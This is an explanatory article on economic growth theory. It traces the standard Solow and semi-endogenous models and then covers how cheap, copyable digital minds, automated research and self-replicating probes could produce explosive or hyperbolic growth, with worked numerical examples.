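# Economic growth with cheap digital minds and self-replicating space probes

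## What makes an economy grow in standard models?

The economics of digital minds and self-replicating machines is about how output, population and income would change if the things that now limit growth could multiply quickly. A digital mind is software that can do a person's mental work and that its owner can copy, whether or not it is conscious. It may be an AI system or a brain emulation (an "em", in the economist Robin Hanson's term), which is a simulation of a particular person's brain made from a scan. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material. Nobody has built one, but today's AI systems already do part of a person's mental work.

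Growth theory is the branch of economics that explains why countries get richer over decades. Most research on these questions changes one or two of the theory's ordinary assumptions, so this section describes the theory with those assumptions unchanged.

### Saving, machines and diminishing returns

Growth theory starts from a production function, a formula that gives total output Y from the inputs, usually capital K (machines, buildings, desks) and labour L (hours of work). People consume part of each year's output and save the rest, and in the simplest models all saving becomes new capital. Some of the old capital wears out each year, which economists call depreciation. The capital stock grows as long as saving exceeds depreciation.

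*A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) introduced the growth model that students still learn first. In its standard form, each extra machine adds less output than the one before if the number of workers stays the same. The Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α), is a common formula with this property. Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, roughly one third in rich countries. With α = 1/3 and one worker, 1 machine yields 1 unit of output a year, 8 machines yield 2, 27 yield 3 and 64 yield 4. Going from 1 unit to 2 therefore takes 7 more machines, and going from 3 to 4 takes 37.

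Now suppose the worker saves 20% of output, a machine costs one unit of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. (Solow counted output net of depreciation. Writing wear separately, as *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) does, makes the arithmetic easier to follow.) With one machine, the worker saves 0.2 and loses 0.05, so capital grows 15% in the first year. With 8 machines, saving and wear are both 0.4, so growth stops at 2 units of output. A worker who began with 27 machines would slide back toward 8, because wear of 1.35 would exceed saving of 0.6.

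Suppose the worker then doubles the saving rate to 40%. Growth resumes, and output rises about 1.6% in the first year. The growth rate falls to about 0.6% after twenty years and to under 0.2% after fifty. The economy eventually settles at 22.6 machines and 2.83 units of output. Output is then permanently 41% higher than before the change, but long-run growth is still zero. Solow's Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), stated the general result: a country that permanently saves more "must therefore grow faster for a while", but its permanent growth rate does not change. An older theory, in which machines and workers combine only in fixed proportions, had seemed to imply that a country with spare labour could double its growth by doubling its saving. Solow found this implausible, and his doubts led to the new model.

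Adding workers keeps total output growing. If the workforce grows 1% a year, capital and output eventually grow 1% a year too, but output per worker settles at a fixed level.

### How easily machines replace workers

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes a particular degree to which machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) gives everyday examples. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes when they get cheaper. Food and other goods have a low elasticity, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory-made and handmade goods have a high elasticity, so people spent a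 larger share of their income on factory-made goods as these became plentiful.

Two inputs are gross complements if the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, and gross substitutes if it is above one. Suppose the supply of one input rises 1%. If the elasticity is one half, the input's relative price must fall 2% before buyers take the extra amount, so its owners' share of income falls. If the elasticity is two, the price falls only 0.5% and their share rises.

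The difference is very large for a worker who keeps receiving more machines. In the table, one worker produces an output of 1 with the first machine, and the initial capital share is one third.

| Machines per worker | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 1.49 | 4 | 11 |
| 512 | 1.50 | 8 | 67 |

With an elasticity of one half, output can never exceed 1.5, however many machines are added. In *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Trammell compares this to giving everyone "bigger and bigger desks". In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call it a "weak link" economy because the scarce input limits total output.

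With an elasticity of two, output per machine never drops below one ninth of a unit, so saving could in principle keep the economy growing forever with a single worker. But easy substitution is not enough. At 20% saving and 5% wear this economy also comes to rest, at 16 machines and 4 units of output, and only a saving rate above 45% would keep it going. Solow worked through a case of this kind in 1956 and found the same fork: if capital is productive enough and people save enough, output per head rises without limit. (The extreme version, with output simply proportional to capital, is the AK model.)

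The present economy seems to belong in one of the first two columns. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a shorter version of the same survey, put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one, based on a review of published estimates. Accumulating machines therefore cannot explain rich countries' past growth.

### The Kaldor facts

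*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) shows that US output per person grew steadily at about 2% a year for nearly 150 years, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several regularities of this kind as a test for growth models. Productivity and capital per worker grow steadily, while the rate of profit, the ratio of capital to output and the division of income between capital and labour show no trend. The two that matter most for what follows are the steady growth of income per head and the roughly constant share of income going to labour.

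Solow's model produces steady growth once technology makes workers more effective. If each worker gets 2% more done every year, the effective workforce grows 2% a year, and adding machines at the same rate doesn't bring diminishing returns. Capital, output and wages all grow 2% a year. In the worked example, the ratio of capital to output settles at the 20% saving rate divided by 7% (5% for wear and 2% for growth), or about 2.9. Jones reports a ratio of about 3 for the United States. In the standard account, technology therefore drives lasting growth in income per person, and capital grows in response.

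Kaldor's facts have held somewhat less well since he wrote. Herrendorf and colleagues find that growth in output per worker has slowed in both the United States and Britain since the 1970s. They also find that the US labour share began to fall around 1990, though the British share dipped and then recovered to two thirds. According to Jones, the US share averaged 65.8% between 1948 and 2000 and was 61.3% in 2012. A quarterly series, whose levels may not be comparable with Jones's, fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). At least in the United States, the constant labour share now looks specific to the twentieth century.

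Steady growth is recent. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States, income per person only about doubled between the year 1 and 1820. It grew 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24% a year from 1820 to 1900, and 1.94% a year from 1900 to 2006.

### Where technology comes from

Solow took technological progress as given. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, derives it from the number of researchers. In the notation of Trammell and Korinek, the growth rate of technology is

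g_A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and c a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given group of researchers can produce.

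Technology can grow at a constant rate only if the two effects cancel, so that L^λ grows exactly as fast as A^β. That requires λ × g_L = β × g_A, where g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Rearranged:

g_A = g_L × λ/β

If researchers are a constant share of the population, their growth rate, g_L, equals the population growth rate. The number of researchers affects how advanced technology is, but growth lasts only if that number keeps rising.

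Trammell and Korinek take a value of about one third for λ/β from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). At that value, technology grows 1% a year if the number of researchers grows 3% a year. Each time technology doubles, keeping the same growth rate requires eight times as many researchers. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the doubling of computer chip density described by Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

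World population has not grown nearly fast enough to produce 2% growth through this formula. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, attributes 80% of recent US growth to rising education and a rising share of people doing research, and less than 20% to population growth. Neither education nor the research share can rise forever. The research share, for example, cannot exceed 100%. If the theory is right, rich countries have been growing faster than their long-run rate, and their growth would fall toward zero if population stopped growing.

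Some economists reject the theory. In rival models, a constant population can sustain constant growth. The data do not settle which models are right, because Bloom and colleagues can estimate the ratio λ/β but not the two exponents separately. Some rival models in effect set both exponents to zero, in which case extra researchers, human or digital, would do little for long-run growth.

### Doubling times and growth curves

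Growth rates are often easier to picture as doubling times. Under continuous growth, the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the rate, so an economy growing 2% a year doubles every 35 years. US income has risen seventeen-fold since 1870, which is slightly more than four such doublings. At high rates, the way growth compounds matters. Output growing 30% a year doubles in 2.3 years if growth is continuous and in 2.6 years if the 30% is added once a year.

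Growth curves differ in what happens to the doubling time. Each curve below takes 35 years to double the first time.

| Curve | Growth rate | Example | First four doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Falls toward zero | Size proportional to time cubed | 35, 44, 56, 70 |
| Exponential | Constant | About 2% every year | 35, 35, 35, 35 |
| Superexponential | Rises | Growth rate itself grows 2% a year | 35, 20, 14, 11 |
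| Hyperbolic | Rises in step with size | Growth rate doubles whenever size doubles | 35, 17.5, 8.8, 4.4 |

Hyperbolic growth is the extreme kind of superexponential growth. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 70 years, and the formula reaches infinity at that date. In the research equation, a steadily growing number of researchers produces exponential growth, while a fixed number produces slow polynomial growth. With λ = 1 and β = 3, for example, a fixed number of researchers takes eight times as long to achieve each doubling of technology as the last. For them to produce hyperbolic growth, ideas would have to get easier to find as technology advanced, so β would have to be negative.

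No economy can reach infinite output. Trammell and Korinek point out that physics also rules out endless exponential growth, and that the useful question is whether output could follow one of the steeper curves for a while before reaching a limit.

### Two assumptions in Solow's paper

Solow stated both of the assumptions that digital minds and probes would remove. The first, in a footnote, is that "capital cannot be used to produce labor." In his model, factories make machines, but the workforce grows at a rate that families determine, independently of the economy. With digital minds, a firm that wanted another engineer could buy a computer and run a copy of an existing digital engineer on it. Mental labour, at least, would then be manufactured, and g_L in the research formula would depend on how fast people could build computers and how many copies they chose to run. Removing the assumption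 completely would also require machines that do physical work.

The second assumption is that production isn't limited by a fixed factor, which is an input, such as land, that investment cannot increase. For now this simplification makes little difference. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, and with a 5% share in a Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling all the machines and workers on a fixed amount of land still multiplies output by 1.93. Fixed resources would slow growth much more if they turned out to be gross complements to everything else, because their share of income would then rise as machines and workers multiplied. In another footnote, Solow remarked that the theory could still apply as long as people could clear new farmland from the wilderness at roughly constant cost. Self-replicating probes would similarly expand the supply of resources by using the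 matter and energy of other worlds. Labour is the input that limits growth today, so probes would matter mainly once machines or digital minds had made labour plentiful.

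## What happens to growth when workers can be copied?

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds computers that can do a person's job to a standard growth model. This lets capital produce labour, a possibility Solow had ruled out in a footnote. Hanson wrote the first version in 1998, but economists usually cite the 2001 version. Even with estimates he meant to be conservative, the economy in the model doubles every year and a half.

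### Hanson's model

Jobs in Hanson's economy complement one another, so better work in one job makes work in the others more valuable. Within a job, however, a person and a computer are substitutes. While computers do only a few jobs, cheaper computers raise the value of everything people still do, and wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, substitution can outweigh this complementary effect, and wages then fall along with computer prices.

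In the IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson compares jobs to a coastline and the ability of machines to a rising sea. On a steep coast, the water can rise for a long time without covering much land. If it then reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise floods many jobs at once. Hanson expects such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines are brain emulations, because their relative strengths would be similar to people's.

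A firm puts a computer in a job once the wage exceeds the computer's yearly cost. That cost includes both interest and the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper. At 5% interest, and with computer prices halving every two years, a $100,000 machine costs about $40,000 a year.

With Hanson's numbers put in, the simplest version of the model is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

where A is general technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. L is human workers plus any machines that can replace them. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input multiplies output by only 1.7.

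Hanson assumes that technology improves 1% a year, that population grows 1.5%, and that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Ordinary capital grows as fast as output, at a rate g. The stock of computers grows at g plus 35%, because the same share of spending buys more of them each year. While all workers are human,

g = 1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.5 × g + 0.02 × (g + 35%)

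and the solution is 4.3% a year, a doubling every 16 years. When machines fill the jobs, labour grows like the stock of computers:

g = 1% + 0.5 × g + 0.27 × (g + 35%)

Now the growth rate g is 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) describe Hanson's result as growth at roughly the rate at which computers improve, about 40% a year, which is slightly below Hanson's own figure.

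In Hanson's formal model, most of the jump comes from the falling price of computers. Labour has a large weight in production, and machine workers would give it the rapid cost decline that only computers have today. If the price of computers stopped falling, the same two equations would give growth of 2.9% with human workers and 4.3% with machine workers, so copying alone would raise growth by about half. In the magazine essay, Hanson expects a larger effect, with the ability to make workers quickly enough by itself to "double or quadruple growth rates". In the model, the halving time of 2.5 years that Erdil and Besiroglu quote for recent AI hardware would give growth of 37%.

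In one variation of Hanson's model, people keep some jobs that only humans can do, such as personal service for customers who value a human server. If these jobs retain a fifth of labour's original weight, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In another variation, computers take over jobs one at a time. Their share of all jobs could rise from a quarter to three quarters in four years if output per person is already growing 22% a year and people's advantage over computers is three times larger at the upper end of that range than at the lower end.

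A third variation lets technology improve with experience, which makes the results very sensitive to labour's exponent. Lowering that exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, and raising that of machines by the same amount, cuts the doubling time from 16 years to little more than one. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. A model whose results change this much with a change of 0.01 in an exponent isn't much use for forecasting, and Hanson kept to the version with a fixed pace of technology.

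Two of that version's assumptions hold growth down: strong diminishing returns, and general technology that improves at a fixed pace. Others raise it, since nothing wears out, firms can produce any machine instantly, and computer prices keep halving no matter how many computers the economy buys. The 45% economy also needs enormous investment. With the preferences Hanson offers as an example, investors would put roughly three quarters of output into new capital.

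### When capital builds its own workforce

A simpler model isolates the effect of copying. Let K be the number of machines, and let each one be a complete worker: a digital mind, the computer it runs on, and whatever tools or robot body it needs. Machines and people are then perfect substitutes, and output is

Y = AK + BL

where A is the yearly output of one machine and B the yearly output of one person. If a machine costs one unit of output, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, as Trammell and Korinek point out.

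People save a share s of output, and a share δ of the machines wears out each year. The stock of machines therefore grows each year by

sY − δK = sAK + sBL − δK

Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

g_K = sA − δ + sBL/K

The last term, the contribution of human workers, shrinks toward zero as machines multiply, which leaves the AK model's growth rate of sA − δ. Because every additional machine supplies its own labour, output per machine never falls below A, and saving alone keeps the economy growing.

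In this example, one person produces 2 units a year and starts with no machines. Each machine takes 1 unit to build and produces 1 unit a year. As in the earlier examples, the saving rate is 20% and machines wear out at 5% a year.

| Year | Machines | Output | Growth of output | Share of output made by the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 11 | 16% | 18% |
| 20 | 51 | 53 | 15% | 4% |
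| 30 | 237 | 239 | 15% | 1% |

Growth starts at 20% because there are no old machines to replace, then settles at 15% (0.2 × 1 − 0.05). With Solow's diminishing returns and the same rates of saving and wear, growth stopped at 8 machines.

Growth depends heavily on A, so copying workers produces fast growth only if the copies are cheap. Growth is 35% at A = 2 and zero at A = 0.25. If a fully automated economy needed as much capital per unit of output as the United States does now, A would be one third and growth would be 1.7%, slower than in the recent past.

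Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap. They use a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour has a weight of 0.7 and ordinary capital 0.3, and fit it to the US economy of 2019. If a digital worker costs c dollars, long-run growth before wear is

g = 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

They put c at about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second. At a 20% saving rate, growth is then 30% a year. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% annual growth in world output, and many later authors have adopted it.

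This estimate could easily be off by a lot. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which Erdil and Besiroglu take as the higher end of Carlsmith's estimates, a worker costs $150,000 and growth is 6%. Reaching 30% would require saving the entire output. The formula also ignores wear, though Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a chip lasts three years when they calculate chip costs. If 30% of all machines wore out each year, the saving rate needed for 30% growth would double to 40%. The $15,000 also doesn't include a body. If every digital worker needed an industrial robot, which Erdil and Besiroglu price at around $100,000, growth at 20% saving would be about 7%, though plenty of mental work needs no body. Cheaper chips and better software would raise growth.

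Building things also takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting investment respond gradually to saving. An average delay of a little over three years reduces growth from 30% to 19%. They consider this effect minor next to the other uncertainties, and it probably is, but it puts growth below their own threshold.

So far A has been constant. If technology raises A by 2% a year, the economy in the table grows 15% a year at first, 35% after 35 years and 75% after 70 years. This growth is superexponential but not hyperbolic. Trammell and Korinek add that under standard assumptions about preferences, people would not cut their saving fast enough to prevent it.

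Fast growth doesn't strictly require automating every industry. Trammell and Korinek describe a case, based on work by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, in which machines can reproduce without people but consumer goods still need human labour. The machine stock grows at sA − δ, as before. If machines and people combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula to make consumer goods, and machines have a weight of one third, consumption grows a third as fast as the machine stock, so 15% growth in machines gives 5% growth in consumption. If machines and people are gross complements instead, consumption grows only as fast as human workers become more productive, however many machines there are.

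Another difficulty Erdil and Besiroglu raise is what the extra output would consist of. Doubling the population might double output without making anyone richer, because the new people consume as much as they produce. If digital workers consume little, they would have to produce more for each human, and each additional unit of the same goods may be worth less. The two reply that bringing everyone in a country up to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude without new inventions. That seems right for the first few hundredfold increases. Beyond that, growth would depend on new products, which copying existing workers doesn't by itself provide.

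### Automation without a breakthrough

The AK model assumes that machine workers are cheap. Trammell and Korinek show that an economy can reach this point without any sudden advance in AI, because rising wages eventually make even expensive robots worth buying. Hanson's model contains the same logic.

In the model, capital can be either equipment, which complements workers, or robots, which replace them. If capital earns one third of output, a dollar of equipment earns one third of output divided by the capital stock. A robot that replaces one worker saves that worker's wage, which is two thirds of output divided by the number of workers. The robot is therefore the better investment when it costs less than twice the capital per worker.

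Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States in 2019 ($70 trillion of capital and 180 million workers) come to about $390,000 of capital per worker. A machine that could do everything an average worker does, and was as durable as other capital, would already have been worth building at twice that, or $780,000. If the machine instead cost $10 million and never got cheaper, nobody would build one today. But if capital per worker keeps growing 2% a year, it will reach $5 million after about 128 years, and the machine will then be worth building.

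After that date, investors split their money between equipment and robots so that both earn the same return. The Cobb-Douglas formula then becomes linear in capital and labour, the same form as Y = AK + BL. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth with a collapsing labour share will probably arrive eventually, whether or not current data show any sign of it.

The argument assumes that such a machine can be built at some price and that this price does not rise along with wages. The second assumption is less secure than it looks. If building robots takes a lot of skilled human work, each increase in wages also makes robots more expensive and delays the date when they become profitable.

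Other models arrive at a linear relationship in different ways. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo divides work into bottleneck tasks, which are essential for growth, and supplementary tasks, which are not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all of the bottleneck tasks, though it may leave some supplementary ones to people. Output becomes linear in computing power and labour, and grows because computing power does. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) assumes that machines and people may be complements at any given moment. As data and capital accumulate, machines can perform more tasks, until they dominate production. Growth can then accelerate so quickly that output becomes infinite at a finite date.

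*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when the income from machines yields enough saving to finance the next round of automation. In the simple model above, the corresponding condition is sA > δ. An economy with profitable robots can still fail to grow quickly if their owners spend most of the income instead of saving it.

### Land and other fixed factors

The weak point of the AK model is that it sets the exponent on capital to exactly 1, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes in *the limits to explosive growth*. That is correct only if machines can reproduce every input, and they cannot reproduce land.

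A slightly smaller exponent would still allow enormous growth. With an exponent of 0.95 and constant technology, the economy in the table above would stop growing only after its machines had multiplied about a trillionfold. The first thousandfold increase would take 59 years instead of 46.

With improving technology, growth never has to stop. Trammell and Korinek combine machines and human workers into a single input, "extended capital", and give it a share ᾱ of income. Land receives the rest:

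Y = A × (extended capital)^ᾱ × land^(1−ᾱ)

In the long run capital grows as fast as output. Land doesn't grow, so

g_Y = g_A + ᾱ × g_Y

g_Y = g_A / (1 − ᾱ)

The formula sums the effects of repeated reinvestment. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which eventually leads to 1% more machines. If land's share of income is 5%, those machines raise output by another 0.95%, which leads to 0.95% more machines, and so on, for a total increase of 20%. In today's economy, machines' share is only about one third, so the same improvement raises output by a total of 1.5%. Automation therefore raises long-run growth by a factor of 20/1.5, or about 13, with no change in the pace of technology.

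The next table assumes that technology improves 1.33% a year, which produces 2% growth in an economy with a constant human workforce.

| Income share of the fixed factor | Long-run growth after automation |
|---|---|
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 7% |

Natural resources' share is now under 5%, so by this formula land slows growth only slightly. Hanson's exponents leave 23% for inputs that nobody can expand, so he needs rapidly falling computer prices to get fast growth.

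Growth would take a long time to reach these long-run rates. If the economy with 15% growth has a 5% land share and technology improves 1.33% a year, its growth rate is still only about 19% after 35 years. For the first few decades, growth depends mainly on how cheaply machines can reproduce. The pace of technology and the share of land matter more later.

A fixed factor limits growth much more if it is a gross complement to other inputs. Suppose a resource starts with a 5% share of income and has an elasticity of substitution of one half with everything else. Ten times as many machines and workers then produce 6.9 times as much output. A hundred times as many produce 16.8 times as much, and the resource's owners then receive 84% of all income. However many machines and workers are added, output stays below 20 times its starting level, a limit that an economy growing 30% a year would approach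 in little more than a decade. After that, according to Trammell and Korinek, output can grow only as fast as people get more out of each unit of the resource or find more of it, for example in space.

Which case applies may depend on the time scale. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often far below one over short periods but rise considerably over longer ones. A very fast expansion could therefore run into shortages that a slower one would avoid. Current use of energy and land is well below the physical limits. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and cities cover only about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and they conclude that output could grow at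 least a hundredfold even without using land and energy more efficiently. At 30% a year, output would grow a hundredfold in less than 18 years.

### The Duplicator, digital people and ems

*The Duplicator*, by Holden Karnofsky, imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people at some cost. Karnofsky argues that for most of history more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Copying people would restore it, and he thinks the economy could then double every year or even every month until it ran short of energy or matter.

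He illustrates this with 100 people who produce one unit each. It takes ten units to make one more copy, and new ideas raise productivity 5% a year. After the first year there are 110 people producing 1.05 units each. This is essentially the AK model with a rising A, and copying makes growth accelerate in it. The population grows 10% in the first year, and its growth rate would reach 20% after about 14 years even if productivity growth stayed at 5%. Whether more copies would also make ideas arrive faster depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

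Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* adds abilities that only software would have. Digital people could run thousands or millions of times faster than biological ones, or run slowly to save money. They could make hundreds of temporary copies of themselves to try different approaches to a problem, then make more copies of the most successful one. Hanson similarly expects firms to train a few machine minds intensively and copy the best.

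The growth models above don't explicitly include these abilities, but most of the abilities amount to cheaper labour. Training costs almost nothing per worker when millions of copies share it, and copying the best worker raises the average. This saving would raise output once in Solow's model, but in the AK model it permanently raises the growth rate. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, halving the cost of a digital worker makes growth before wear 62% faster. Speed is an exception if a mind running ten times as fast needs ten times the hardware, because it then does no more work per dollar than ten ordinary copies and helps only with work that has to happen in sequence.

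Karnofsky also considers the objection that digital people would lack bodies. He thinks this matters little because they could design and direct robots for mining, chip manufacturing and energy production, which would expand the supply of computers that digital people run on. Trammell and Korinek's case of self-reproducing machines supports him on the growth of machines, but it also shows that consumption could lag well behind if consumer goods still needed human workers.

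Hanson's own forecasts for an economy of brain emulations, or ems, go far beyond his 1998 model. On The Jim Rutt Show podcast, he estimated that such an economy would double roughly every month. This matches a historical pattern he describes in IEEE Spectrum. The foraging population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, so each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the last. He writes that another jump of that size would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Two past transitions are also thin evidence for a third, and the 1998 paper cites his earlier projection that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, which has not happened.

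In the AK model, output can double every month, but only if machines are very productive. With a 20% saving rate, they would have to produce output worth their own cost about every nine days. If their owners reinvested everything, this could take about six weeks.

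## Can digital researchers make growth keep accelerating?

Digital minds could do research as well as production. Better technology would then raise output, and higher output would fund more digital researchers, who would improve technology further. But ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so growth keeps accelerating only if the supply of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

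### Automating research alone

Suppose machines can do all research, but production still needs people. In the semi-endogenous formula, capital K then takes the place of researchers:

g_A = c × K^λ × A^(−β)

As before, λ measures the returns to adding researchers and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek assume that people remain the bottleneck in production, so output is roughly proportional to A × L, where L is the human workforce. Capital grows in line with output, so it is proportional to A × L too. Substituting this into the formula, and letting c absorb the constants, gives

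g_A = c × L^λ × A^(λ−β)

With a constant workforce, whether growth accelerates depends on the last exponent. If λ equals β, the technology term drops out of the right-hand side, and technology grows at a constant rate. If λ is larger, each advance speeds up the next one and growth is hyperbolic. If λ is smaller, growth slows over time.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about one third, which suggests that growth would fade. If λ = 1 and β = 3, for example, a doubling of technology lets the economy run twice as many digital researchers but makes ideas eight times harder to find, so growth falls to a quarter of its previous rate. With a fixed number of human researchers, it would fall to an eighth.

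A growing workforce can still keep growth steady. If population grows at a rate n, a constant g_A requires λ × n = (β − λ) × g_A, or

g_A = n × λ/(β − λ)

With the same values, long-run technological progress is n/2 a year when research is fully automated, compared with n/3 when people do it, where n is the population growth rate. At 1% population growth, automating all of the world's research would raise long-run technological progress only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

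The transition could be much more dramatic. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain and the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. If total research effort doubled at that pace, with λ = 1 and β = 3, technological progress would rise from 1.33% a year to about 17% in four years.

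The acceleration could not continue for long on spending alone. Information-processing equipment now takes a little under 2% of US output, and five more doublings of that share would bring it to about half. After that, research effort could grow only as fast as chips improved or the economy expanded, and progress would slow again. These assumptions are also generous, since setting λ = 1 assumes that researchers don't duplicate one another's work, and many fields need laboratories as well as chips. Even so, Trammell and Korinek think a temporary burst could have permanent effects, because machines that can automate production would arrive sooner.

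### The condition for hyperbolic growth

Now let machines contribute to production as well. With the number of people constant, output and technological progress are

Y = A × K^α

g_A = c × K^ξ × A^(−β)

up to constants. Here α is the weight of capital in production and ξ is its weight in research. If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ. In the long run capital is proportional to output, so K is proportional to A × K^α. Solving for K shows that it is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and putting this into the research formula gives

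g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is positive, which means that

ξ/(1−α) > β

The left side measures how much a technological advance speeds up research once people have reinvested the extra output, and the right side measures how much the same advance slows research by using up the easier ideas. Rearranging the condition gives 1 − α < ξ/β, where 1 − α is the share of income that goes to inputs investment cannot multiply, mainly human workers and land. With fully automated research, that share has to be smaller than λ/β.

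| | People still do most production | Machines do all production |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of capital in production, α | 1/3 | 0.95 |
| Weight of capital in research, ξ | 1 | 1 |
| Difficulty of finding ideas, β | 3 | 3 |
| ξ/(1−α) | 1.5 | 20 |
| Growth with a constant population | Slows toward zero | Hyperbolic |

In the first economy, workers and land receive two thirds of income, well above the limit of one third. In the second, only land remains, and it receives 5%. This is so far below the limit that machines wouldn't need to do all of the research. A weight of 0.2 for machines in research would be enough, though 0.1 would not. With no land constraint (α = 1), any positive weight would be enough.

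The test is a poor guide to how soon growth takes off, because its algebra assumes that capital has already caught up with output. The machine economy from the previous section is a better guide. It has no land constraint and grew 15% a year with constant technology. In the last column, research effort rises in proportion to the number of machines, with λ = 1 and β = 3.

| Year | Growth of output, technology improving 1.33% a year | Growth of output, automated research |
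|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 19% | 24% |
| 20 | 22% | 51% |
| 25 | 24% | About 110% |

The last column reaches infinity after about 29 years, a sign that the model fails before then. During the first decade, however, automated research adds only five percentage points to growth that is already very fast, and nearly all of the early growth comes from machines building machines.

A scarce natural resource could end the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek show that if the resource is a gross complement to everything else, growth begins to slow once the resource's rising share of income is large enough to reverse the inequality. If λ/β is one third, this happens when the share reaches a third, compared with less than 5% today. So growth could accelerate for a long time even in this less favourable case.

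The same equations have been tested against history once. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used them with people in place of machines, assuming that population had always grown with output, to explain why population growth sped up over a million years. The fit gives some support to the feedback loop, but it can't show what λ and β would be for digital researchers.

### Would digital researchers have higher or lower returns?

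The estimate of one third comes from human researchers in the whole economy. It may be so low partly because expanding research has meant hiring less able people. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who correct for this and get a λ/β of about three fifths. Digital research could expand without this problem, because a laboratory could run more copies of its best researcher. At three fifths, automating research alone would raise long-run growth from 0.6n to 1.5n. A λ/β of three fifths would still be just short of what hyperbolic growth requires while workers and land receive two thirds of income.

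Digital researchers might also benefit from working as a single mind. A larger computing budget could be used to run one large, closely integrated system, whereas a human research team consists of separate brains that exchange information slowly through speech and writing. Closer integration could raise λ, and it could also lower β if ideas get harder to find partly because people cannot consider large combinations of earlier ideas at once.

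Returns look much higher in the industries that digital minds depend on. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it, which implies a λ/β of about 5 if chip research doesn't depend on progress in other industries. That assumption is doubtful, because chipmakers buy their optics, chemicals and machine tools from other industries. For software, Trammell and Korinek cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, so λ/β for software is somewhat above 1. If these returns held after automation, AI research could accelerate even if people still did all the production.

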